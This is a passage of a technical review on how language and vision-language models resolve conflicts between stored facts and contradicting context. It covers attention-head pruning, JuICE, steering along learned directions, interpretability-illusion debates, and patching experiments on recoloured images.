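The head is also more specialised than its label suggests. Its weights promote geographical words, including "Italy", "Athens" and "Japan". On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the same rescaling made both memory and context answers less common and invalid answers more common. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes similar specialisation in ordinary recall. Some heads attend to the words that express a relation and extract many attributes of that type, some attend to the subject, and "mixed" heads do both. Their contributions add up at the last token. A head that supplies place names would favour memory in a test about capitals even if it did not favour memory in general.

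### Following both answers to the last token

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the path of information through the model in more detail. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, and used only capitals it could recall when the prompt contained no false sentence. They analysed prompts that produced the memory answer separately from those that produced the context answer.

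They first set the output of attention or MLPs to zero at one part of the prompt, across about five layers at a time. Removing early MLPs had a large effect on the probability of the model's answer, while removing late ones had little or none. At the last token, attention in the middle and late layers was crucial. They also checked which word each sublayer's output most favoured at that token. Attention output matched the model's final answer far more often than MLP output did, mostly in layers 24 to 48.

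Next they blocked the last token's attention to chosen parts of the prompt, about nine layers at a time. The last token received information from the question in the same order that Geva and colleagues had found for prompts without a conflict, with the relation ("capital") arriving in the early to middle layers and the subject ("France") after it. In the middle to late layers, the last token also received information from the subject and the city in the false sentence ("The capital of France is Rome").

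When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking its access to "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its access to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely. This "France" can support the true answer because it comes before "Rome", so its vector can't contain anything from the false claim. The model can enrich it with stored facts as it would without a conflict. Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises when late heads merge information from stored facts with information from the false claim.

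Jin and colleagues also put a true sentence before the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and it appeared to copy "Paris" from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the subject. They think this suggests a mechanism that chooses between internal and external knowledge. Simple addition could also explain the result, with memory and the true sentence both raising the score for "Paris". If copying alone raised it enough to make "Paris" the top answer, blocking recall would make little difference.

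### Choosing heads to prune

To identify the responsible heads, the team first used gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each head. Because a gradient can mix one head's influence with that of others, they switched to path patching. The procedure for finding context heads has three steps:

1. Run the original prompt and record every head's output.
2. Replace the false city with a placeholder, run the model again and record the outputs.
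3. Rerun the original prompt with every head fixed at its original output, except for one head, which gets its output from the placeholder run.

The head's score is the average amount by which this replacement reduces the context answer's lead:

score = [P(context) − P(memory)] in the original run − [P(context) − P(memory)] in the patched run

For memory heads, the placeholder replaces the country and the two answers swap places in the formula. The method, called PH3, then prunes the heads that most oppose the desired source by setting them to zero. Pruning 5% of heads (60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL) usually worked well.

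Jin and colleagues chose which heads to remove using only the capital-city relation, then also tested the pruned models on other relations. The table gives averages over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the rows below the first, these averages are calculated from Jin and colleagues' results for each model.

| Relation | Memory answers (%), before | After pruning for memory | Context answers (%), before | After pruning for context |
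|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |
| Official language | 27 | 71 | 73 | 87 |
| Country of a city | 37 | 55 | 62 | 88 |
| Continent of a country | 28 | 55 | 72 | 79 |

On capitals, pruning raised the share of answers from memory, whereas telling the models to answer from memory lowered it in all eight, in GPT-2 XL from 59.2% to 12.5%. On the other three relations, the instruction raised LLaMA2-7B's share, though by less than pruning did. Jin and colleagues describe the heads they found as universal, but every relation in the table is geographical, so a group of heads that specialise in place names could explain much of the transfer. Suppressing one answer also does not always restore the other. On continents, pruning LLaMA2-13B to favour memory cut context answers from 93.3% to 45.4% but raised memory answers only from 5.6% to 11.9%, leaving more than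 40% of answers that were neither.

Jin and colleagues also gave three models open-domain questions with five retrieved passages each. Pruning 3% of the heads raised the rate of correct answers by 3.8 to 6.6 percentage points, but pruning 5% gave smaller gains. They note that they didn't measure what the models lost through pruning, and that the heads may have other functions.

Path patching also affects where the important heads appear to be, because it holds every other head fixed and so excludes a head's influence on what later heads retrieve. PH3 can therefore find heads that write an answer, but it would miss a head that carried a selection signal to them. The evidence that conflicts are resolved late in the forward pass therefore mainly shows where the answers reach the last token.

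Pham and colleagues found that the highest-ranked heads were similarly concentrated in the final layers when both conflicting facts came from training. Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B were exceptions, with some of these heads in layer 0, though the method is less reliable that early in the network.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the false claim is presented differently. Their terse prompts state a falsehood once, such as that the capital of France is Beijing, then repeat the sentence up to the missing word. Their coherent prompts expand the claim into a paragraph that describes Beijing as the heart of France, then ask the question.

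They removed the attention heads of Gemma-2B one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer on terse prompts.

| Head removed | Terse: context answer | Terse: memory answer | Coherent: context answer | Coherent: memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
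| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

On terse prompts, removing any of these four heads helps the context answer, so all four favour memory. Li and colleagues call them "context heads" because removing them has this effect, but they are memory heads in Jin and colleagues' sense. On coherent prompts, the heads in layers 8 and 15 still favour memory, while those in layers 9 and 13 favour context. Li and colleagues call this a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, by which they mean that one head can contribute to both answers and its input determines which it helps more.

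This is a small sample from one small model, and coherence may not be what causes the change. The coherent prompts are also longer, include an explicit question and repeat the false answer; in the published example, "Beijing" appears three times. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the false sentence twice instead of once brought context answers to 85–97% in every size of Pythia they tested, so repetition alone might change which source a head favours. Whatever the cause, a ranking of heads based on terse prompts would be wrong about two of these four heads when the prompts are coherent.

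Li and colleagues also removed the attention or MLP output of entire layers. Nearly every removal made the memory answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely on coherent prompts. They treat this as further evidence that components change function, but it is weaker evidence than the table. Without a conflict, the memory answer's probability starts high, so damage to the network will tend to lower it, while on coherent prompts it starts near zero and can hardly fall. In the table, by contrast, removing heads from the same model on the same coherent prompts moved the answers' probabilities in both directions.

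Removing more heads together did not always make the memory answer more likely. On coherent prompts, its probability was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 when the team removed the most helpful head, and 0.24 when they removed the top three. Removing the top ten gave only 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had helped. Li and colleagues' explanation is that removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a later head that was carrying the context answer may start carrying the memory answer. Removing that later head then removes the memory answer too.

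### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to deal with both problems. It chooses heads using four example questions, each written in three forms, with no conflict, a terse conflict and a coherent conflict. It scales every head up and down and keeps only those that do not make the desired answer less likely on average in any of the three forms. It then takes the best five of these in smaller models or the best ten in larger ones.

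The model then processes each prompt twice. The first run is normal and saves the chosen heads' outputs. In the second run, JuICE adds a multiple of the saved output to each chosen head:

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

The factor β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken, and the team sets its size on validation data.

They explain the benefit of the saved outputs with a toy transformer that has two layers and one head in each. The first head labels each token with the token before it. The second uses these labels to find the word that followed an earlier appearance of the current token, which gives the context answer. It also attends to the subject and retrieves the stored fact. In a conflict it does both at once, and the context answer wins if

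exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ determine how much the head attends to the context word and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly each one's answer counts. The toy model resolves the conflict without any selection signal.

Suppose the second head adds 8 points to London and 2 to Paris in the first run (the numbers are invented). Removing the first head takes away the labels that led to London, so the second head now adds 1 point to London and 6 to Paris. If we delete both heads in a single run, we lose those 6 points and the model can only guess. JuICE also removes the first head, but it keeps the second head and subtracts the output saved from the first run from its new output. Paris ends with 6 − 2 = 4 points and London with 1 − 8 = −7.

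Li and colleagues also prove that, in an even simpler model, ordinary training on both tasks can produce a head with this double function. They don't show that the heads in Gemma developed this way.

The table compares the method with PH3 and with a version of the method that chooses and scales heads in the same way but runs the model only once. It gives the average percentage of correct memory answers over six relations, including athletes' sports, book authors and company founders. For all three methods, the heads were chosen using data on capital cities.

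| Model | Conflict | Unmodified | PH3 | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Terse | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma-2B | Coherent | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Terse | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Coherent | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Terse | 11.0 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Coherent | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |

On terse conflicts, PH3 nearly matches JuICE in Llama 2 and slightly beats it in OLMo 7B (78.4% against 77.5%). The methods differ more on coherent passages, where JuICE leads PH3 by 45 points in Llama 3. About 35 of those points come from choosing heads that help across all three forms and scaling them instead of deleting them, and the second run adds the other 11 or so. In Gemma, the second run contributes more, about 21 of 31 points.

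The relations outside geography also show that pruning can damage a model's recall. After PH3 removed heads from Gemma to reduce its reliance on context, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, so some of those heads must have been helping it recall authors. But PH3 raised Llama 3's accuracy on the same questions from 55.6% to 75.3%. JuICE improved both models. Its gains shrank but remained large when Li and colleagues reworded the prompts, with Llama 3 scoring about 71% on both kinds of conflict.

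JuICE can also push a model towards context. Over five datasets, it raised Llama 3's average from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for PH3, but it raised the average of Phi-2, a smaller model, only from 48.3% to 52.2%. JuICE's results were weakest on NQSwap, the dataset of real passages with a swapped name. On that dataset, three of the six models did worse with JuICE than with context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference. StableLM 2 1.6B scored 13.0% with JuICE and 37.0% with context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding doesn't require locating any heads, so finding the components that influence a conflict doesn't guarantee the best way to control it.

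### Stable heads without fixed roles

JuICE relies on heads that push the answer in the same direction whether the prompt contains no conflict, a terse conflict or a coherent one, so it could not work if every head switched unpredictably between favouring memory and context. Five or ten such heads were enough to reverse most answers. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also helped with sports and authors, whereas the single head that Yu and colleagues found did not transfer beyond geography. Some heads therefore have fairly stable effects, but researchers have to test several kinds of prompt to find them. The number of heads needed may also depend on the model, since Dotsinski and colleagues found less specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

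The label "context head" is still too broad for most practical purposes, because a prompt can contain both reliable and unreliable claims. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tested JuICE with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Their benchmark requires a model to ignore a user's unsupported opinion but follow a supplied passage, even when the passage contradicts its memory. JuICE selected entirely different heads to suppress for each goal. When He and colleagues fitted it to both goals at once, the best setting was no intervention.

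The result is consistent with the original account, which predicts separate sets of heads, because resisting the user means weakening heads that carry claims from the prompt, while accepting the passage means weakening heads that carry memory. But it shows a limit of adjusting a head by a fixed amount, since a head that copies both the opinion and the passage can't be strengthened and weakened at the same time. He and colleagues had more success by changing how much attention the model paid to particular words. Their method has the model mark the user's opinion and the relevant passage, then weakens attention to the opinion and strengthens attention to the passage. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's wrong opinion in 6.0% of cases and the conflicting passage in 60.2%.

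The late heads also can't fully explain how a model chooses. If the same head favours memory after one prompt and context after another, the difference must come from its input, which earlier layers produce. That input could carry a single selection signal or a mixture of cues, such as how often the false answer appears or how the question is phrased. Removing heads one at a time cannot separate these possibilities, and neither can comparing models before and after further training, which may move the heads themselves.

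## Swapping activations to find where the choice of source is made

Minder and colleagues looked for a selection signal in the input to the late attention heads, using pairs of prompts with the same sources and question but different instructions about which source to use. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that a model can set a selection signal first and retrieve the answer afterwards. The evidence is weaker for ordinary conflicts, where the model isn't told which source to use.

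### Changing only the instruction

The controllable context sensitivity task combines a context, an instruction and a question. When the context gives London as the capital of France, the right answer is London if the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and Paris if it is "Ignore the context".

Changing only the instruction isolates the choice of source better than swapping London for Rome would, because both prompts mention London and ask about France. Any difference in a copied activation must therefore come from the instruction. The activation could still contain the answer if the model had already retrieved it, so the team also had to find out when that happens for each answer.

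They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions, so a model that always follows the context scores zero. The main questions came from BaseFakepedia, which covers 23 kinds of fact and supports each false answer with a fluent paragraph. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 45%. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples raised this to 95%, and they searched for the signal in the fine-tuned model.

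### Different pairs, different windows

Minder and colleagues patched only the output of attention, and only at the last token, because attention is what brings information there from the rest of the prompt. To see which answer was forming at each layer they used a Patchscope, which has the model itself translate an intermediate vector into a word. Llama has 32 layers, so there are over four billion combinations of layers to patch. The team searched them in three steps:

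1. Copy attention outputs from one run into the other, starting at layer 0 and adding a layer at a time, until the first run's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some depth.
2. Drop layers from the bottom of this range until the probability falls below that level.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, also copy the layers where its probability changes sharply, until it clearly leads at the output.

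The table shows the layers they found, counted from zero.

| What differs between the two prompts | Attention layers that change the answer when copied |
|---|---|
| The instruction (copying from "ignore" into "listen") | 12–16 |
| The instruction (copying from "listen" into "ignore") | 13–15 |
| The country in the question, so the memory answer differs | 15–21 and 24 |
| The city in the context, so the context answer differs | 15–25 and 30, or 24–31 alone |

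The second row is the most informative. After the team copied layers 13–15 from the "listen" run, the model answered London, yet the Patchscope gave London a low probability until after layer 24. The layers after 15 ran unpatched on a prompt instructing the model to ignore the context, so they must have retrieved London themselves in response to something the copied activations added. A selection signal would have this effect, and the late memory and context heads would be natural candidates for reading it.

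The identity of the context answer can arrive well after the model chooses its source. The Patchscope could have missed an early trace of London, but the last row supports this conclusion independently. When the false city differed, copying attention from layer 24 onwards was enough to change the answer.

The order is less clear for the memory answer, because layers 15–21 overlap with the layers that process the instruction. The model may begin to retrieve Paris while it is still processing the instruction. Copying only layers 15 and 16 failed to transfer a different remembered answer, which means much of the retrieval happens later. Retrieval also depends mainly on attention. Copying every MLP output at the last token raised the other prompt's remembered answer to at most 54%, while copying a few attention layers raised it to 86%.

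All four rows are critical windows in one model on one kind of question. The search finds a sufficient set of layers, but the team reports alternatives that work as well.

### Reducing the choice to one number

If the instruction leaves a simple signal, a single direction in the residual stream might hold it. Let h be the last token's vector after layer 16, the end of the window, and let u be a direction of length 1. The product uᵀh measures how far h points along u, so we can split h into a part along u and a remainder:

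h = (uᵀh)u + [h − (uᵀh)u]

The first part equals uuᵀh, and the remainder equals (I − uuᵀ)h, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. To transfer the choice from one run to another, we keep the target run's remainder and take the part along u from the source run:

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h(target) + uuᵀh(source)

Minder and colleagues learned u by repeatedly making this swap, measuring the probability of the source run's answer, and adjusting u to increase it, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They minimised the average of −log p(source answer) over pairs that went in both directions. The approach builds on distributed alignment search, a general method for learning which direction to swap.

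Once we know u, we no longer need a second run. We can replace the part along u with a number c of our choosing:

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h + c·u

For Llama the team used c = 6 for context and c = −6 for memory, which they picked on validation data.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then uᵀh = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the part along u is (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). With c = −6 the new part along u is (−3.6, −4.8), so

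h′ = (0.8, −0.6) + (−3.6, −4.8) = (−2.8, −5.4)

The vector's component along u has changed from 2 to −6. The part of the vector at right angles to u is the same as before, so it still holds any information the model stores there, such as which country the question is about.

### Steering with no instruction in the prompt

The team then deleted the instruction and set c by hand. If u controls the choice, the same prompt should produce London with one value of c and Paris with the other. They learned one direction per model family, in the fine-tuned instruct model, and also applied it to other versions of the model. The table gives pair accuracy (%) with the written instruction and with steering instead. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

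| Version | Llama-3.1 8B: told | Steered | Mistral 7B: told | Steered | Gemma-2 9B: told | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 95 | 83 | 92 | 74 | 84 | 48 |
| Instruct, untuned | 45 | 73 | 11 | 72 | 44 | 60 |
| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 25 | 88 | 23 | 92 | 3 | 76 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 83 | 20 | 97 | 40 | 78 | 8 |
| Base, no examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

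Changing one number at one layer recovers most of the effect of the instruction in the fine-tuned Llama. The result for the untuned instruct models is more important because it shows that fine-tuning on the task did not create the mechanism. These models could already answer from either source, and steering selected the source more reliably than a written instruction did.

The zeros in the last row are weak evidence about u, because without examples the base models could not do the task with an instruction either, and with ten examples in the prompt steering worked very well. The fine-tuned base models are a more serious problem, because they follow the instruction well but the direction barely controls them. Minder and colleagues suggest that these models' weights have moved furthest from the model in which the team learned u. If so, different training can move the signal elsewhere, which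 fits poorly with the paper's description of the subspace as "fundamental". The wording used in training also matters. When the team fine-tuned Mistral's instruct model on a numerical setting ("Context weight: 0") instead of a sentence, the model scored 92% with that setting but only 8% with steering.

The direction carried over to other kinds of question. In fine-tuned Llama, steering reached 77% on questions that need an extra step of reasoning, compared with 92% for the instruction. On arithmetic problems where the context redefines a number, such as "5 = 9", steering reached 37% and the instruction 53%. Both methods worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context.

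The team also measured activations along u without intervening. For each of twelve combinations of Llama version and instruction format, they compared the average value along u under the two instructions. The gap correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908, and the correlations for Mistral and Gemma were 0.871 and 0.975. So models that follow the instruction also separate the two cases along u. But they will also differ between the two cases in many other ways, so the correlation can't show that they use u.

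### How a learned direction can mislead

Learning u means searching for anything that changes the answer, so the search may find a route that the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains. Swapping the part of an activation along a direction changes the output if that part differs between the two prompts and later components respond to it. A direction can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated halves. The "disconnected" half differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later components. The "dormant" half could affect the output but normally has the same value in both prompts.

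Their toy network turns an input x into three internal values, (x, 0, x), then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The signal runs through the third value, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the part of its internal values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the corresponding part from a run on 5. This direction leaves out the third value. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to work because the output matches the run on 5, but it produces that output by activating the second value, which normally doesn't carry the input.

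The same thing happened in GPT-2 small, on sentences that introduce Mary and John, then have John give something away, and stop where the model should name Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to copy the other name. This is a selection signal in a simpler setting, since it directs where later heads attend. Makelov and colleagues learned one direction inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that later components cannot read. For the residual stream, they considered only what the three main copying heads can read. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each swap closed. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

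| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without its unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction appears to carry nearly half of the signal. Yet swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly helped the right answer, and most of the direction's effect depended on a part that the rest of the model doesn't use. The team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that the same mechanism explains why editing layers that don't store a fact can still change it.

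Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that information spread over many units will usually overlap with parts that later layers ignore, so the test can reject good explanations. It even rejects the toy network's third value, because the swap yields 1.8 instead of 5 once the value's unread part is removed. They also note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that answers are the wrong measure, because several components share the signal and one of them could matter without flipping the answer on its own.

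The two groups disagree mostly about the MLP. Both found that patching along a direction in the residual stream can change which source the model uses, and in Wu and colleagues' run this produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time. This result favours Minder and colleagues, whose direction is also in the residual stream. Every update to the last token passes through that stream, so an earlier component can't bypass the patch by sending the same signal along another route.

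A residual-stream direction could still be partly artificial. To rule this out in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues traced the heads that write to their direction and checked that it resembled the direction the copying heads respond to most. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 reads their signal but don't identify the heads that write or read it.

Steering also sets Llama's values along u to 6 or −6, while its natural values run only from about −3 to 2. The 83% therefore measures the effect of a stronger signal than Llama naturally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including swaps along learned directions, produced activations unlike natural ones even when behaviour changed as intended.

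### Conflicts in which nobody names a source

Steering shows that researchers can control the answer by setting the value along u, but not that the model sets this value itself when a prompt contains a conflict and no instruction. The correlations above come only from prompts that name a source. A direct test would record the value along u on conflicting prompts without an instruction, check whether it predicts the source the model follows, and then hold it constant to see whether the choice changes.

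Results from closely related models are suggestive. When the prompt contained no instruction, Zhao and colleagues' probes of Llama3-8B predicted the winning source best at about layer 16. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion began to affect the answer at about layer 12, before any answer was readable. Both depths fall within the window for the instruction. But the opinion signal pointed to an answer, not a source, and neither study measured u.

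Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested a one-dimensional subspace on a wider range of cases, including ones where memory and context conflicted, where they agreed, and where the model needed both. The values along the direction overlapped across these cases and averaged close to zero, so the team concluded that one dimension is not enough. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has no choice to make when the sources agree. Zero is also not a natural midpoint, since the values that Minder and colleagues plotted for Gemma ran from about −20 to 120.

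Islam and colleagues propose two orthogonal directions, one for memory and one for context. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they patched activations between prompts that asked for both sources and prompts that asked for only one. The results pointed to layers 13–18 for memory and 15–17 for context, close to the earlier window. Across three models and four datasets, setting the values along the two directions by hand gave the same answers as explicit instructions in 83–96% of cases.

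They also tested the directions without an instruction naming a source, using 450 examples from RAGTruth, a collection of document-based tasks in which annotators have marked unsupported statements. Without steering, a larger Llama model judged 243 of the responses to contain hallucinations. Setting a lower memory value cut this to 202, setting a higher context value cut it to 221, and doing both cut it to 193. The balance between sources therefore seems to influence ordinary answers, although the effect is modest and the comparison has no random direction as a control. Without steering, memory's share of the combined signal averaged 54% in hallucinated responses, only slightly more than the 51% in the rest.

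The choice of source may involve more than one signal. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) estimates a direction for reliance on supplied text before further training, and reports a second, largely independent direction. In three of four tests, adding one direction still changed behaviour even with the other removed.

### Comments that contradict the code

Sources can conflict in programs as well as in factual questions, because a comment or function name can disagree with what the code does. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In the first version, the comments, names and code agreed. In the second, they changed a word in a comment or name, such as "even" to "odd". In the third, they changed the code, for example by replacing a 0 with a 1. The model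 had to predict the program's output, which depends only on the code, without being told what to trust.

When a function's code disagreed with its comment or name, correct predictions by four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 64.4% when the comment or name had changed and to 44.4% when the code had changed. Many of the wrong answers matched the misleading words. These rates don't measure how often comments mislead models in ordinary software, because the team kept only functions that misled at least one of the four models.

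The team then copied one token's whole residual vector at one layer from one version into another. They measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the answer of the version the vector came from, with 1 meaning all the way.

| Token | Layer with the largest effect (median) | Size of that effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited word or symbol | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
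| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows are nearly inevitable, because replacing the edited word's vector in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, and replacing the last token's vector near the end copies a nearly finished answer. The middle row is more informative, although its size partly reflects the team's decision to count only tokens with an effect of at least 0.3, typically just one per run.

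These results don't identify a selection signal. The two versions differ in content, as prompts about London and Rome would, so the patch may carry the content "odd" rather than a decision to trust the comment. A test equivalent to Minder and colleagues' would keep the comment and the code fixed and change only an instruction about which to follow.

Minder and colleagues patched only the last token, so their search could not detect whether one source had already changed how the model represented the other, settling part of the conflict at earlier tokens. The code study raises this possibility. In one Qwen2.5 example, Abdelsalam and colleagues changed the word "even" to "odd", and the effect passed through the 0 in the code's test for even numbers. The misleading word had changed how the model represented the code many layers before the answer formed. When they asked the models to write unit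 tests, the effect also passed through words the model had just generated, at layers 11–13, before reaching the expected value in the test.

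## Patching and removing components when an image contradicts memory

A vision-language model faces a context–memory conflict when a picture contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by showing a blue strawberry. A picture can take up hundreds of tokens, while a false sentence takes up only a few, so the choice of which tokens to patch matters more for pictures. Two 2026 studies tested the effect of copying the last token's vector, using the same pictures. Copying it almost never changed the answer in one study but often did in the other, largely because the studies changed different parts of the prompt and patched at different depths.

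### A blue strawberry and two questions

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, the set of pictures that most of this work uses. They took objects with a well-known colour, found a realistic picture of each on a white background, and changed only the object's hue, to one of the five colours that a vision-language model ranked least likely for it. The set has 575 recoloured objects, each with its original picture, and 877 pictures that reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects, such as a fly larger than a strawberry.

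The team asked two questions about the pictures. For a strawberry recoloured blue, "What color is this strawberry?" calls for the context answer, blue, and "What color are most strawberries?" calls for the memory answer, red. Three 7-billion-parameter models answered the first question correctly for 82–84% of the recoloured objects. They answered the second correctly for 84–87% of objects in their normal colour, but for only 38–47% of the recoloured ones, because the picture often led them to give the colour it showed.

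Golovanevsky and colleagues then used the logit lens on the second question. In LLaVA-Next, the memory answer rose in the middle-to-late layers before the context answer overtook it near the end. They conclude that models start from memory and switch to the picture later. However, the leading answer changed in only 58% of LLaVA-Next's colour examples, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. In the last two models, one answer usually led throughout, without a late switch.

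### Crossover depth and what the model has seen

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, applied the lens to ten models of up to 72 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "What color is the banana?" about 493 recoloured objects, and the right answer was the colour in the picture. At each layer they took the highest score among six forms of each answer, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". They defined the crossover layer as the first layer where the context answer overtook the memory answer and stayed ahead at the next layer.

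The average crossover came 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL, with the other models in between. Crossover depth was a poor predictor of how often a model favoured the context answer. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% and favoured the context answer on 96% of pictures, while InternVL2 crossed over at 66% and favoured it on only 58%. Across the seven models of similar size, the rank correlation between these two measures, calculated from the paper's figures, is about −0.36.

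The gap between the two scores at the final layer had a correlation of 0.85 with success. But the team counted a success whenever the context answer had the higher final score, so a model with a larger average gap will almost inevitably have more successes.

Larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL crossed over earlier, relative to their depth, and followed the picture more often. In the larger LLaVA-v1.5, the crossover came later, moving from 42% to 52% of depth, and the success rate stayed at 91%. *Bigger Is Not Better*, a 2026 study of six model families, found instead that larger models relied more on memory. Its pictures include a dog with five legs, and counting legs may be harder than naming a colour.

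Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested whether models answered from memory because they had failed to register the colour. They trained probes to detect the altered colour and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In every model they tested, the probes scored at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through and about 0.99 or higher by the middle. The probes' confidence in early layers differed by at most 0.022 between pictures the models got right and those they got wrong. The team concludes that the models register the colour but fail at "arbitration", the choice between sources.

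This comparison depends on separating successes from failures, which the lens may not do reliably. At the final layer of InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the correct colour ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next words, probably because the models were about to begin a sentence rather than name a colour. Under the lens, 212 of InternVL2's 493 pictures (43%) counted as failures, but the unmodified model got 83.6% of the test pictures right in the team's later steering experiment. Many of the supposed failures may therefore have been correct answers.

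Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Seeing or Knowing?* that models register the altered detail. They trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the image tokens' vectors at a model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary pictures, so it could not have learned to draw the altered details. They then tested it on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Human annotators counted the altered number in 93–98% of the redrawn pictures, although the three models had answered almost none of the questions about the originals correctly.

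The leg count was therefore still present in the image tokens at the end of the network, though it may never have reached the last token.

### What replacing every token can show

To test how the picture's information affects the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on the normal picture, such as a yellow banana, and saved the vectors at one layer. They copied these vectors into the run on the blue banana and checked whether the answer changed from blue to yellow. The table gives the range across models, with 100 pictures per model.

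| Vectors replaced | Answers that changed from the picture's colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

The last row seems to show that the model chooses between the colours at or after the patched layer. But replacing every token would have much the same effect at any layer. Let X(l) be the vectors of all the tokens after layer l. The next layer calculates its output from these vectors alone:

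X(l+1) = F(X(l))

Here F stands for everything the next layer does. If we replace all of X(l) with the vectors from the yellow-banana run, X(l+1) and every later layer will match that run, and so will the predicted next word. The patch removes the conflict, so it can't show where the model would have resolved it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls patching at all positions "uninformative" for this reason and patches only the last token before the model's choice.

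The same reasoning explains why none of the 900 patched examples changed from the memory answer to the context answer. The yellow-banana run contained no information about blue, so it could hardly have changed the answer to blue.

It also casts doubt on the team's explanation for the patches that failed. In some of these cases the model had already given the memory answer, and in others the patched model named neither colour, which the team takes as evidence of redundancy across layers. But earlier layers can affect the next word only through the vectors that the patch replaces. A more likely reason is that the model didn't give the expected answer to the normal picture either.

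Replacing only the image tokens is more informative, because the text tokens, including the last one, keep their vectors from the blue-banana run. If the answer still changes to yellow, the text tokens didn't yet contain enough information to keep it blue, and later layers must have taken the colour from the image tokens. In seven of the nine models, this patch worked at least 97% as well as replacing everything. The figure was 81% in the smaller InternVL2 and 70% in the smaller Qwen2-VL, so some of the colour information had probably reached the text tokens in those two.

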